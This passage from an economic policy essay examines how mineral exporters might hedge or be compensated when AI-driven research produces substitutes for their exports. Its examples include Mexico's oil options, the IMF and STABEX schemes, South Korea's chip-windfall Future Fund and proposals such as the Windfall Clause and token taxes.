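The options cost about 0.1% of GDP a year on average, according to Ma and Valencia (2024), in *Welfare gains from market insurance*. They paid out 0.5% of GDP in 2009, 0.6% in 2015, 0.3% in 2016 and 0.2% in 2020, or 1.6% in total. Twenty years of fees at that average come to about 2%, so Mexico has probably paid somewhat more than it has received, as people with house insurance usually do. The IMF makes the same comparison and notes that sellers may charge more than the expected loss to earn a profit.

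Ma and Valencia still estimate that the programme is worth as much to Mexicans as a permanent 0.44% rise in consumption. About 90% of that gain comes from cheaper borrowing, because lenders worry less about a default when a price crash can't ruin the year's budget. In Ma and Valencia's model, the options lower interest rates on Mexico's debt by 0.19 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the options are fairly priced, but the gain disappears only if sellers charge well above the fair price.

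The protection lasts one year. In the example, the state could have insured 8 million tonnes, matching its 80% share of the rent. When the price fell from $100 to $55, it would have received $45 a tonne, or $360m, exactly its loss. But the next year, banks would sell options only at prices close to $55. The payout would equal one year of withdrawals from the fund. Mexico had insured its 2015 oil exports at $76.40 a barrel, but after the oil price collapsed, it could insure its 2016 exports at only $49.

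A government could also sell its mineral years ahead at a fixed price, with no upfront fee. But if the price then rises, the government misses the gain, and voters notice. Ma and Valencia describe how Ecuador lost money on oil contracts in 1993 and appointed a committee to investigate allegations of corruption. Buying insurance every year is politically easier because officials can defend a fee better than a missed windfall.

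### Debt that shrinks with the price

A commodity-linked bond protects the borrower for as long as the bond lasts. Suppose the state pays $60m a year on its debt, and the contract makes each payment proportional to the mineral's price. If the price falls from $100 to $55 and stays there, the payment falls to $33m for the rest of the bond's life, say 15 years. Such a bond suits a lasting loss better than Mexico's options do.

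The relief is small, though, because linked bonds reduce only the state's debt payments. The $27m saved is 7.5% of the lost revenue. To save the full $360m, the state would have needed debt payments of $800m a year, as large as its entire original budget. Linked bonds can prevent a default, but they don't cover the lost revenue needed for other spending, such as teachers' pay.

Investors also charge extra for bonds that are unfamiliar and hard to resell. Most existing examples favour lenders. Suriname's 2023 debt deal, reached after it defaulted, gave bondholders a share of future oil royalties, so they gain if oil income is high. Oil-backed loans can even worsen the damage from a fall in prices. Chad borrowed about $1.4bn from the commodity trader Glencore in 2014 and agreed to repay it from its oil sales. When the oil price halved, repayments took most of the government's oil income, and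 Chad had to renegotiate the loan twice within four years.

### Compensation from the IMF and Europe

International lenders have also tried to cover lost export income directly. The IMF created its Compensatory Financing Facility in 1963 to lend to countries whose exports had temporarily fallen for reasons outside their control. *The Stabilizing Role of the Compensatory Financing Facility* (1988) reports that the facility provided more than a quarter of all IMF credit between 1976 and 1985.

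The loan depended on the gap between one year's exports and a five-year average centred on that year, which included forecasts for the next two years. The state in the example used to export $1bn of its mineral a year and now exports $550m. If forecasters expected a full recovery the following year, the average would be $887m and the state could ask for $337m. If they correctly expected no recovery, the average would be $699m and the state could ask for $149m. The gap would fall to about $70m in the second year and then to zero. Countries whose loss was permanent therefore got the least help. A limit based on each country's size in the IMF often cut the amount further, and borrowers had to repay within five years.

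That made sense for a loan, since a state with a permanent loss would struggle to repay it. The IMF's review concluded that most price shocks need some adjustment as well as money, and that the facility was unsuitable for many of the countries using it. From 1983 borrowers had to accept the IMF's usual economic conditions. *Compensatory Finance* (Hewitt, 2007) blames this requirement for the facility's decline. After 2000 a country could borrow without an IMF programme only if its foreign payments were otherwise healthy. No country used the facility again, even after the September 2001 attacks hit tourism, and the IMF abolished it in March 2009.

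The European Community's STABEX scheme paid grants from 1975 to former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It compared each crop's export earnings with their average over the previous four years. Had it covered minerals, the exporting state would have qualified for $450m in the first year, then about $338m, $225m and $113m, and nothing after that. Because the baseline was an average of past earnings, the payments would have shrunk gradually, much like those in the second plan for the fund.

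In practice STABEX fell far short of this. Payments often arrived so late that the price had already recovered, and they came out of a fixed aid budget, so the recipient had less aid for other purposes. Hewitt criticises the scheme for failing to separate temporary slumps from long-term decline. The Comoro Islands collected payments every year while their economy shrank, and the Solomon Islands government came to rely on the payments to cover its deficits. Less than a quarter of the money went into new industries. More than a third passed through national commodity boards, most of which governments later abolished for inefficiency or corruption.

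The way governments used the money was as much to blame as the formula. A grant that shrinks over four years suits a permanent loss if the government spends it on retraining and new industries. European officials added conditions over time, but these often required governments to spend the money on the declining crop.

A guaranteed price worked better for a few countries. Under the Sugar Protocol, Europe bought 1.3 million tonnes of cane sugar a year from 18 countries at close to its own high internal price, whatever the world price was. Hewitt credits this with giving Mauritius, Barbados, and Trinidad and Tobago time to develop other industries. The guarantee lasted 34 years, much longer than any fund in the example could, and European consumers paid for it. Hewitt also says it may have kept some other countries growing sugar when they should have switched to something else.

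### Who would sell cover against a discovery

The banks that insure Mexico against a fall in oil prices can protect themselves by selling oil futures to airlines and investors. Few minerals have a futures market large enough for that, and even oil has few buyers for contracts ten years ahead. Insurance against the end of a market would have to come from somebody willing to keep the risk rather than pass it on.

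An insurer would first need to estimate how likely the discovery is. Suppose it offered to pay the state $360m a year for ten years if a substitute appeared. If the chance were 2% a year, the fair fee would be $72m a year, or 15% of the state's mineral revenue. At 1% it would be $36m, and at 5% it would be $180m. Nobody can say which probability is right, whereas insurers can price hurricane cover because they have a century of storm records. The World Bank sold investors a catastrophe bond for Jamaica in 2024, and Jamaica received the full $150m after Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025.

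Insurers normally manage risks by spreading them. An insurer covering 20 exporters of different minerals, each with an independent 2% risk a year, would face five or more payouts in the same year less than once in 20,000 years. AI weakens this protection. If the same models search for substitutes for all 20 minerals at once, several discoveries could come at about the same time, and five payouts of $3.6bn each would cost the insurer $18bn.

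Another problem is that some buyers might know more than the insurer. A chemical company or AI laboratory close to a discovery, or an exporter that had heard about it, could buy cover cheaply just before the announcement. If payouts depended on the mineral's price, a large exporter could also trigger one by flooding the market. Payouts would instead need to depend on something the exporter can't control, such as the output of factories making the substitute.

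The natural sellers of this insurance are the mineral's buyers, who save $450m a year in the example when its price falls. A manufacturer could promise to pay $90 a tonne for ten years, which would cost it nothing now and would protect the exporter later. But if the price fell to $55, the manufacturer would still be paying $90 while its competitors paid $55, and it would have a strong reason to renegotiate or break the contract. The Indian company Petronet had a long-term contract for Qatari gas, but in 2015 it bought much less than it had promised after other gas became far cheaper. To keep the customer, the Qatari supplier RasGas agreed at the end of that year to roughly halve the price and drop a penalty of more than $1bn.

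Investors might sell the insurance as part of a large portfolio if they were well paid for it. An exporter could also buy shares in companies that would gain from a substitute for its export, as Norway does to some extent by owning shares worldwide. Neither would protect an exporter fully, because much of the gain from a discovery goes to customers and to founders whose companies are not yet for sale.

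### Diversifying before the shock

Depending less on the commodity would protect exporters most completely, but they have mostly failed to do so. Between 1980 and 2010, exports became more concentrated in most oil and mineral producers, according to research that Olvera and Spinola cite. Ross and Werker also find a lack of diversification in the 13 African countries they class as resource-rich. Export shares somewhat exaggerate the failure, because a rise in the oil price increases oil's share even if other exports stay the same.

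Dutch disease is part of what makes diversification difficult, since resource income raises the wages and prices that new exporters have to pay. Skills matter too. In *What drives successful economic diversification in resource-rich countries?*, Lashitew, Ross and Werker find that countries more dependent on resources do worse on measures of education and knowledge, both of which are correlated with diversification. Countries with large resources relative to their population do better on education and infrastructure. These are correlations, but they suggest that having resources is less of an obstacle to diversification than having little else.

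Several of the countries best known for diversifying did so after their resource income fell. Oil and gas made up about four fifths of Indonesia's exports in the early 1980s. When prices fell, the government devalued the currency in 1983 and 1986 and made it easier to export manufactured goods. By the mid-1990s oil and gas had fallen to about a quarter of exports, because exports of clothing, shoes and plywood had grown so much. Indonesia had a very large low-wage workforce, which Botswana and Kuwait lacked. It had also prepared during the boom by spending oil money on schools, roads and rice farming.

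Replacing lost tax revenue takes longer than replacing exports. The mineral in the example brought the government $480m from $1bn of exports, because the state could take 80% of the rent. A clothing factory earns little rent, and a government might collect 20% of the income it generates. To replace $360m a year, the country would need new industries producing $1.8bn of income, almost twice the value of the old mineral exports. If those industries began with $200m of income and grew by 15% a year, they would take about 16 years to reach $1.8bn, and the fund would have run out a decade earlier.

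The choice of new industry also matters more if discoveries arrive quickly. A copper exporter that moves into cobalt depends on two minerals for which the same kind of AI search could find substitutes. Sewing and call centres, the usual next steps for low-wage countries, may become easier to automate at the same time. Tourism and food grown for local customers are harder to replace, but they earn little rent, so a government that relied on them would have to build the ordinary tax system that mineral revenue had let it avoid.

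## Proposals for saving and sharing AI windfalls

Exporters hurt by a discovery could recover more easily if the countries and companies that gained from it shared some of the money. South Korea is the first country to try saving an AI windfall on a large scale, though the debate there has been almost entirely about how to divide the money among Koreans.

### Korea's citizen dividend

On 11 May 2026, Kim Yong-beom, policy chief to South Korea's president, wrote on Facebook that the profits of the AI boom rest on an industrial base the whole nation built over half a century. He therefore proposed returning part of those profits to every citizen as a "Universal Citizen Dividend" and cited Norway's oil fund as a precedent, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026).

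The next day the Kospi share index, which had been close to 8,000, fell by as much as 5.1%. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI* (2026) reports that it recovered some of the loss after Kim explained that he meant excess tax revenue. A dividend paid from existing corporate tax costs shareholders nothing extra, so the partial recovery suggests that investors had feared a new levy on chip profits, which would have made their shares worth less. However, a labour dispute at Samsung was also worrying them. The presidential office called the post a personal opinion. Park Su-young, an opposition lawmaker, called the idea socialist and said that nobody knows when the chip boom will end and that companies need their profits for the next round of investment.

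The size of a dividend depends on whether the government distributes the windfall itself or only the returns from investing it. South Korea's government expects 158.5 trillion won of above-trend tax revenue in 2027. Divided among nearly 52 million people, that would be a one-time payment of about 3 million won ($2,300) each. If the government invested the money and paid out 3% a year, the rate Norway aims for, each person would get about 90,000 won ($70) a year.

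Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000. The dividend gives voters a reason to protect the fund, but it also competes with schools and roads for state money when oil revenue falls. In 2016 the governor halved the payment to help close a budget gap, and Alaskans have argued about its size ever since.

### The Future Fund

Korea's government decided to create a fund instead of paying everyone a dividend. President Lee Jae Myung confirmed the plan in July, and on 2 December parliament passed a 2027 budget that includes it. The Future Fund is expected to start with 201.5 trillion won (about $150bn), according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

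The budget ministry distinguishes "windfall revenue", which is tax revenue above its long-term trend, from "excess tax revenue", which is tax revenue above the government's own forecast. Suppose a country collected 100 last year and its tax revenue usually grows by 5% a year, so the trend for this year is 105. If the government forecasts 150, it counts 45 as windfall revenue and budgets it for the Future Fund in advance. If it then collects 160, the last 10 is excess tax revenue, which it can also use to repay debt or pay for extra spending during the year. The fund should receive 158.5 trillion won of windfall revenue and 39.2 trillion won of excess tax revenue.

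Jun (2026), in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, explains that the trend is the average growth of national tax revenue over the past ten years. If revenue later falls below the trend, the government can move money from the fund back into the ordinary budget. However, a ten-year average will soon include the boom. If revenue grows 5% a year for nine years and 50% in the tenth, the average is 9.5%. Unless the ministry corrects for this, it will save less of the next boom and can start withdrawing sooner. Chile asks outside experts to estimate the long-run copper price, and their estimate is harder for a finance minister to influence. Chile's rule also limits total spending, while the Korean definition only decides which account the money enters first. Korea's total budget for 2027 is 13.3% larger than the original budget for 2026, according to Korea Pro's *South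 Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026).

The fund also changes who controls the money. Under the old formulas, about 40% of any extra domestic tax revenue went automatically to local governments and schools, even though the number of Koreans aged 3 to 17 fell from 8.8 million in 2010 to 5.9 million in 2025. The government's plan excludes the windfall from those formulas. Opposition lawmakers estimated that this would move 63 trillion won into the fund, which would spend only 17.9 trillion on regions and education (Kim Min-ji, 2026, on the news site iNews24).

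### What the fund may buy

In 2027 Korea's "future fund" will spend about 39 trillion won on projects and hold 129.2 trillion in reserve, Financial News reported on 3 December. The largest share of the project money, 13.7 trillion, is for new industries. These include AI, nuclear fusion, quantum technology, aerospace and advanced biology, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). The rest is for regions, education and young people.

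Critics doubt that much of this is investment. Parliament's budget office found that 46.7% of the project money in the original proposal would pay for programmes likely to need funding every year, such as a child allowance (Financial News, 1 November 2026). Yet the office expects no windfall revenue in 2029 or 2030. A review by parliamentary staff found that 40% of the project money replaced the funding of existing programmes. The Korea Herald's editorial *Future fund's misuse* (2026) called the fund a "piggy bank" and objected to spending on ministers' official residences.

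The government replies that supporting young people and poorer regions is also an investment. This is reasonable in a country with one of the world's lowest birth rates, where an allowance that persuaded couples to have children might do more for growth than a quantum laboratory. But the allowance will still need funding in 2029. Parliament moved eleven programmes worth 6.9 trillion won, including the child allowance and marriage grants, out of the fund and into the ordinary budget and other funds. The move makes the fund look more like an investment fund, but the programmes cost the same.

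Parliament also cut the share of each main spending item in the fund that the government can change without a vote, from 30% to 20%, and allowed the fund's surplus to be used to redeem government bonds (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). The opposition had wanted from the start to use the windfall to reduce debt. In late November, 52 economists made a similar case, pointing out that the government planned to borrow 100 trillion won in the same year it put 104 trillion into reserve. The government was paying 4.07% on its bonds and expected to earn 3.85% on the reserve, Financial News reported on 28 November.

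On 104 trillion won, that gap costs about 230bn won a year, or less than 0.01% of GDP. Mexico spends about ten times that share of its GDP on oil insurance that lasts only a year. The budget office calculated that using 30 trillion won to reduce borrowing would save 1.2 trillion won a year in interest, but the government would also give up about 1.1 trillion won of income on that money, leaving a net saving of about 0.1 trillion.

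Korea's need for a reserve depends largely on whether it could borrow the money again later. The presidential office argues that if it spent the whole windfall on reducing debt in 2027, it might have to issue more than 100 trillion won of bonds in 2028 (iNews24). That would be an inconvenience for a country with good credit, because investors would probably still buy the bonds. Botswana would have gained much more from a cash reserve, because investors were reluctant to buy its bonds after diamond revenue collapsed. The economists are probably right that Korea doesn't need so large a reserve, but the cost of holding it is too small to be a strong objection. A stronger objection is that a visible reserve is easy to spend. Parliament had already used 4.1 trillion won of the money for other programmes before the fund opened.

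### Whether an investment fund works as a buffer

Money already spent on a fusion laboratory can't pay teachers in a bad year, so only the reserve can act as a buffer. A reserve of 129.2 trillion won would cover two tax shortfalls the size of 2023's, which was 56 trillion won. If the reserve also had to fund the original plan's recurring programmes, at 21.2 trillion won a year, it could cover one such shortfall and that year's programmes, then fund the programmes for about two and a half more years.

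The reserve must also keep its value in a chip slump. On 6 November the Kospi fell by 6% amid fears of tighter American regulation of AI, and SK Hynix lost 10.4% (Park, 2026, *Black Friday*). On 25 November the index fell by another 6.2%, to 4,698, after banks warned that growing supply could push down memory prices by 2028 (Park, 2026, *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh*). That was about 41% below the 8,000 it had approached in May. If the government had put the whole reserve into a Korean index fund at that level, it would have lost more than 50 trillion won just as the outlook for tax revenue from chipmakers got worse.

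The government has so far planned to place nearly all the reserve with financial institutions, aiming for a return of about 3.8%, and the budget minister has considered temporarily using the investment pool for public funds (Segye Ilbo). That is safer than buying shares. But when the government submitted its bill in September, opposition lawmakers complained that it would decide the permitted investments, the target return and who bears losses only after the law passed. A sensible rule would forbid the reserve from buying shares in chipmakers or their suppliers, even when those companies are doing well. Foreign government bonds would suit it better, but buying them means selling won, which is already weak.

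A long boom would make these proposals less urgent. The money for 2027 looks fairly safe because much of it comes from profits that companies earned in 2026. The money for 2028 is less certain, since in the Bank of Korea's bad scenario memory chip prices that year would be 51% below its main forecast. The presidential office expects the fund to finance projects over three or four years and doesn't describe it as permanent, so it is closer to a plan for spending the proceeds of one boom over several years than to Norway's fund.

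### A pledge by AI companies

Korea can tax the windfall because the chipmakers are Korean. Most countries have no large AI company to tax, so some researchers have looked for ways to share the profits worldwide. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the best-known one in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would promise now to give away part of its future profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. The report includes an example in which the share given away rises with profits in bands, like income tax brackets.

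| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would start paying once its annual profit passed $120bn. A company with $200bn of profit would give away $0.8bn, and one with $3 trillion would give away about $371bn.

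The Korean boom shows how high these thresholds are. If Samsung and SK Hynix split this year's expected $520bn in chip profits equally, each would owe about $1.4bn under the clause, and could owe up to $65bn in Korean corporate tax. The clause would matter only if one company became far more profitable than any company has ever been.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies might sign a promise to share windfall profits because it costs little today and earns goodwill from staff, the public and governments. But if the profits arrived, keeping the promise would become very expensive. The company could move the profits to a subsidiary that had never signed, or use its very large legal budget to challenge the contract in court. A court can enforce the promise only if somebody has the right to sue, so the contract needs to name a recipient.

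OpenAI's history shows that a company can change a voluntary promise to share very large profits before it earns them. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. In 2025, long before any investor had reached the cap, OpenAI removed the limit in a restructuring. The non-profit received a valuable stake of about 26%, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the terms.

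The Windfall Trust, a non-profit organisation, is trying to design an institution that could hold AI wealth and distribute it across borders. Its *Windfall Policy Atlas* catalogues policies for sharing the gains. No large AI company had signed a Windfall Clause by the end of 2025, so the trust had no windfall to distribute. Preparing early is still useful, because a company that wanted to avoid paying could cite the lack of a trustworthy recipient.

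### Taxes and public wealth funds

Semafor reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all suggested some form of basic income paid for by taxes on AI companies. Amodei's version, from May 2025, was a "token tax" that would give governments perhaps 3% of what a company earns each time someone uses its model. Anthropic's policy ideas that October included taxes on AI use and national wealth funds with stakes in AI. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

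Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) suggest a narrower source of money in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They warn that the gains from AI-driven science will otherwise collect in a few rich companies and states, partly because companies train models on publicly funded research. Under their proposal, when a discovery relied on public computing or data, a contract would automatically return part of the licence fees to the public computing centre.

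| Plan | Who pays | When it starts paying | Who receives | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's Future Fund | Korean taxpayers, mainly chip companies | Tax revenue exceeds its ten-year trend | Programmes in Korea and a reserve | A law that parliament can change |
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | Profit exceeds 0.1% of world output | People worldwide, through a body still to be chosen | A contract that somebody can enforce |
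| Token tax | AI companies, and customers through higher prices | The first sale | Residents of the taxing country | Tax law |
| Public wealth fund | Whoever supplies the money or shares, such as taxpayers or AI companies | The investments earn a return | Citizens of the country that owns it | Legal ownership of the shares |
| Royalties on discoveries | Companies that license the discovery | The licence earns fees | Public research computing | The terms for using public computers or data |

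A token tax would raise money even while AI companies were unprofitable, but little at first. A 3% tax on yearly sales of $100bn would raise $3bn, about $9 for each American. It would also make AI more expensive for hospitals and small firms that use it well. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that governments should turn first to consumption taxes as wages shrink, because taxing AI as a tool of production could slow the growth meant to fund everything else.

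A wealth fund needs a way to acquire shares. Buying a 10% stake in companies worth $10 trillion would cost $1 trillion at market prices. In 2021, Sam Altman suggested that large companies pay a yearly tax, in shares, worth 2.5% of their value. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly by exchanging grants for shares. Such deals cost the state less than buying shares outright, but companies may begin to expect that any grant could later be exchanged for a stake in them.

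AI shares would be a poor reserve for Korea because they would fall in the same slump as its tax revenue. They would suit a country whose main risk is that AI will replace workers and shrink taxes on wages, since AI companies should then become more valuable. Even a country with no AI industry, such as an exporter of office services, could buy foreign AI shares if its government had savings to invest.

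### Compensating exporters

Most of these plans would pay people in the country that gains from the discovery. A Korean allowance would not help a diamond sorter in Botswana, and a royalty on a discovery would go to public laboratories in the inventor's country. The Windfall Clause has the widest reach, but it depends on one company making very large profits, and a discovery can ruin an exporter without producing profits that large.

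In the mineral example, nearly all the gain goes to the buyers. A patent holder that earned $25 a tonne on 1.8 million tonnes of the substitute would make $45m a year, and giving all of it away would cover only an eighth of the exporting state's loss.

Compensation would therefore have to come mainly from buyers. If their governments charged $10 a tonne on the 11.8 million tonnes of mineral and substitute used each year, they would raise $118m, about a third of the state's loss, and buyers would still save $35 a tonne. A charge of about $30 would cover the whole loss and leave buyers saving about $15. Manufacturers in a country that refused to take part would have an advantage, because they would get the cheap material without paying the charge.

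Governments have sometimes accepted this kind of responsibility. From 2006 the European Union cut its guaranteed sugar price by 36% over four years and paid more than €1.2bn to the former colonies that had been selling sugar at that price. The EU had caused the loss by changing its own policy, and the countries affected were few and easy to identify. When a laboratory discovers a substitute for an export, the exporting countries cannot blame their losses on a government's decision.

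The closest legal precedent is in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which promised help to developing countries whose mineral exports lost value because of deep seabed mining. After rich countries objected to this part, a 1994 agreement limited the help to a fund financed only by what the seabed authority has left after its running costs. No company had begun commercial mining under the treaty by 2025, so even that weaker promise is untested. Oil exporters have done worse in climate negotiations. Under the 1992 climate convention, governments must consider countries that depend on fossil fuel income, and Saudi Arabia spent years asking for compensation, but no fund replaces lost oil revenue.

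There are strong arguments against permanently replacing an exporter's lost revenue. Buyers have no obligation to keep buying its product, and a government that collected rent for decades could have saved some of it. Compensation could also keep a corrupt government in power, or pay it to continue growing a crop that nobody wants, as STABEX sometimes did. These arguments are weaker against a grant that phases out over four or five years, because the government needs time to build a tax system and the buyers have large savings to pay from. Such a grant may also cost rich lenders less than a default.

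A mineral exporter has little to bargain with once factories are producing a substitute. Before then, its customers still need the mineral, and it can offer them a secure supply in return for a promise of help if a substitute is developed. A clause in a long-term supply contract or trade agreement is therefore more realistic than a new world fund, but it would leave out the poorest exporters, whose customers could easily buy elsewhere.

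### Notice, delay and payment

Governments could also slow the discovery down. In the mineral example, a five-year delay would cost the buyers $490m a year, while the exporting state and its mine owners would keep $450m a year, so the world would lose only about $40m a year. Compensation would avoid this loss. If buyers paid the exporters the full $450m, they would still be $40m better off than under the delay, and the world would get the extra output immediately.

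Delay does much more harm when a discovery lets people do new things instead of buying the same things for less. If the elasticity of demand were 2 instead of 0.4, buyers would want about 9 million extra tonnes at $55, and each year of delay would cost the world about $200m. Cheap energy could create this kind of new demand in countries where hundreds of millions of people have no electricity. Delaying a cure is worse, because no later payment makes up for a death. If a disease kills 200,000 people a year and a new drug would save half of them, a phased introduction that halves the number treated in the first year would lead to 50,000 avoidable deaths.

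When a government can't afford to buy a cure for everyone out of one year's budget, it can borrow the money, treat everybody now and repay the loan over several years. Treating 100,000 patients at $20,000 each costs $2bn, or about $247m a year if the money is borrowed at 4% and repaid over ten years. Some American states instead phased in Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug, by limiting it to the sickest patients. Shareholders in the companies that make the older drugs could bear the losses, though the companies' workers might need help finding other jobs.

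Phased introductions also have a poor record of preparing incumbents. In 1995 rich countries agreed to remove their import quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years, but their industries used the time partly to postpone the change. Governments could choose the order and began with products that hardly mattered, so about half of the trade was still under quota on the last day. When the remaining quotas ended on 1 January 2005, Chinese exports surged, and the United States and the European Union imposed new limits within months.

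Compensation worked more smoothly for American tobacco. In 2004 Congress ended the quota system that had kept tobacco prices high, and paid quota owners and growers about $10bn over the next ten years. A levy on cigarette makers and importers, who gained from cheaper tobacco, financed the payments, so the gainers compensated the losers, as they would in the mineral example. Congress alone could impose the levy on everyone who sold cigarettes in the country.

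Delaying a substitute is also less effective when several AI systems find it at about the same time. A government that holds up the product at home can't stop factories elsewhere from making it, so the exporter's price still falls. An international ban would need every country with the technology to agree, including the biggest importers.

Advance notice costs much less, and in the oil example it reduced the fall in price from 20% to 4%. Governments could require companies to report large factories for a substitute when they apply for building permits, and publish the planned output. Exporters would then have at least the one to three years that construction takes to prepare. The notice should be public, because an exporter that learned privately could sell its mineral years ahead to customers who hadn't heard. Public notice can make owners sell sooner, as the green paradox predicts, so an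 exporter with a large stockpile might lose some of its revenue early. Exporters whose mines can't raise output quickly face less of this risk and have more time to use the notice.
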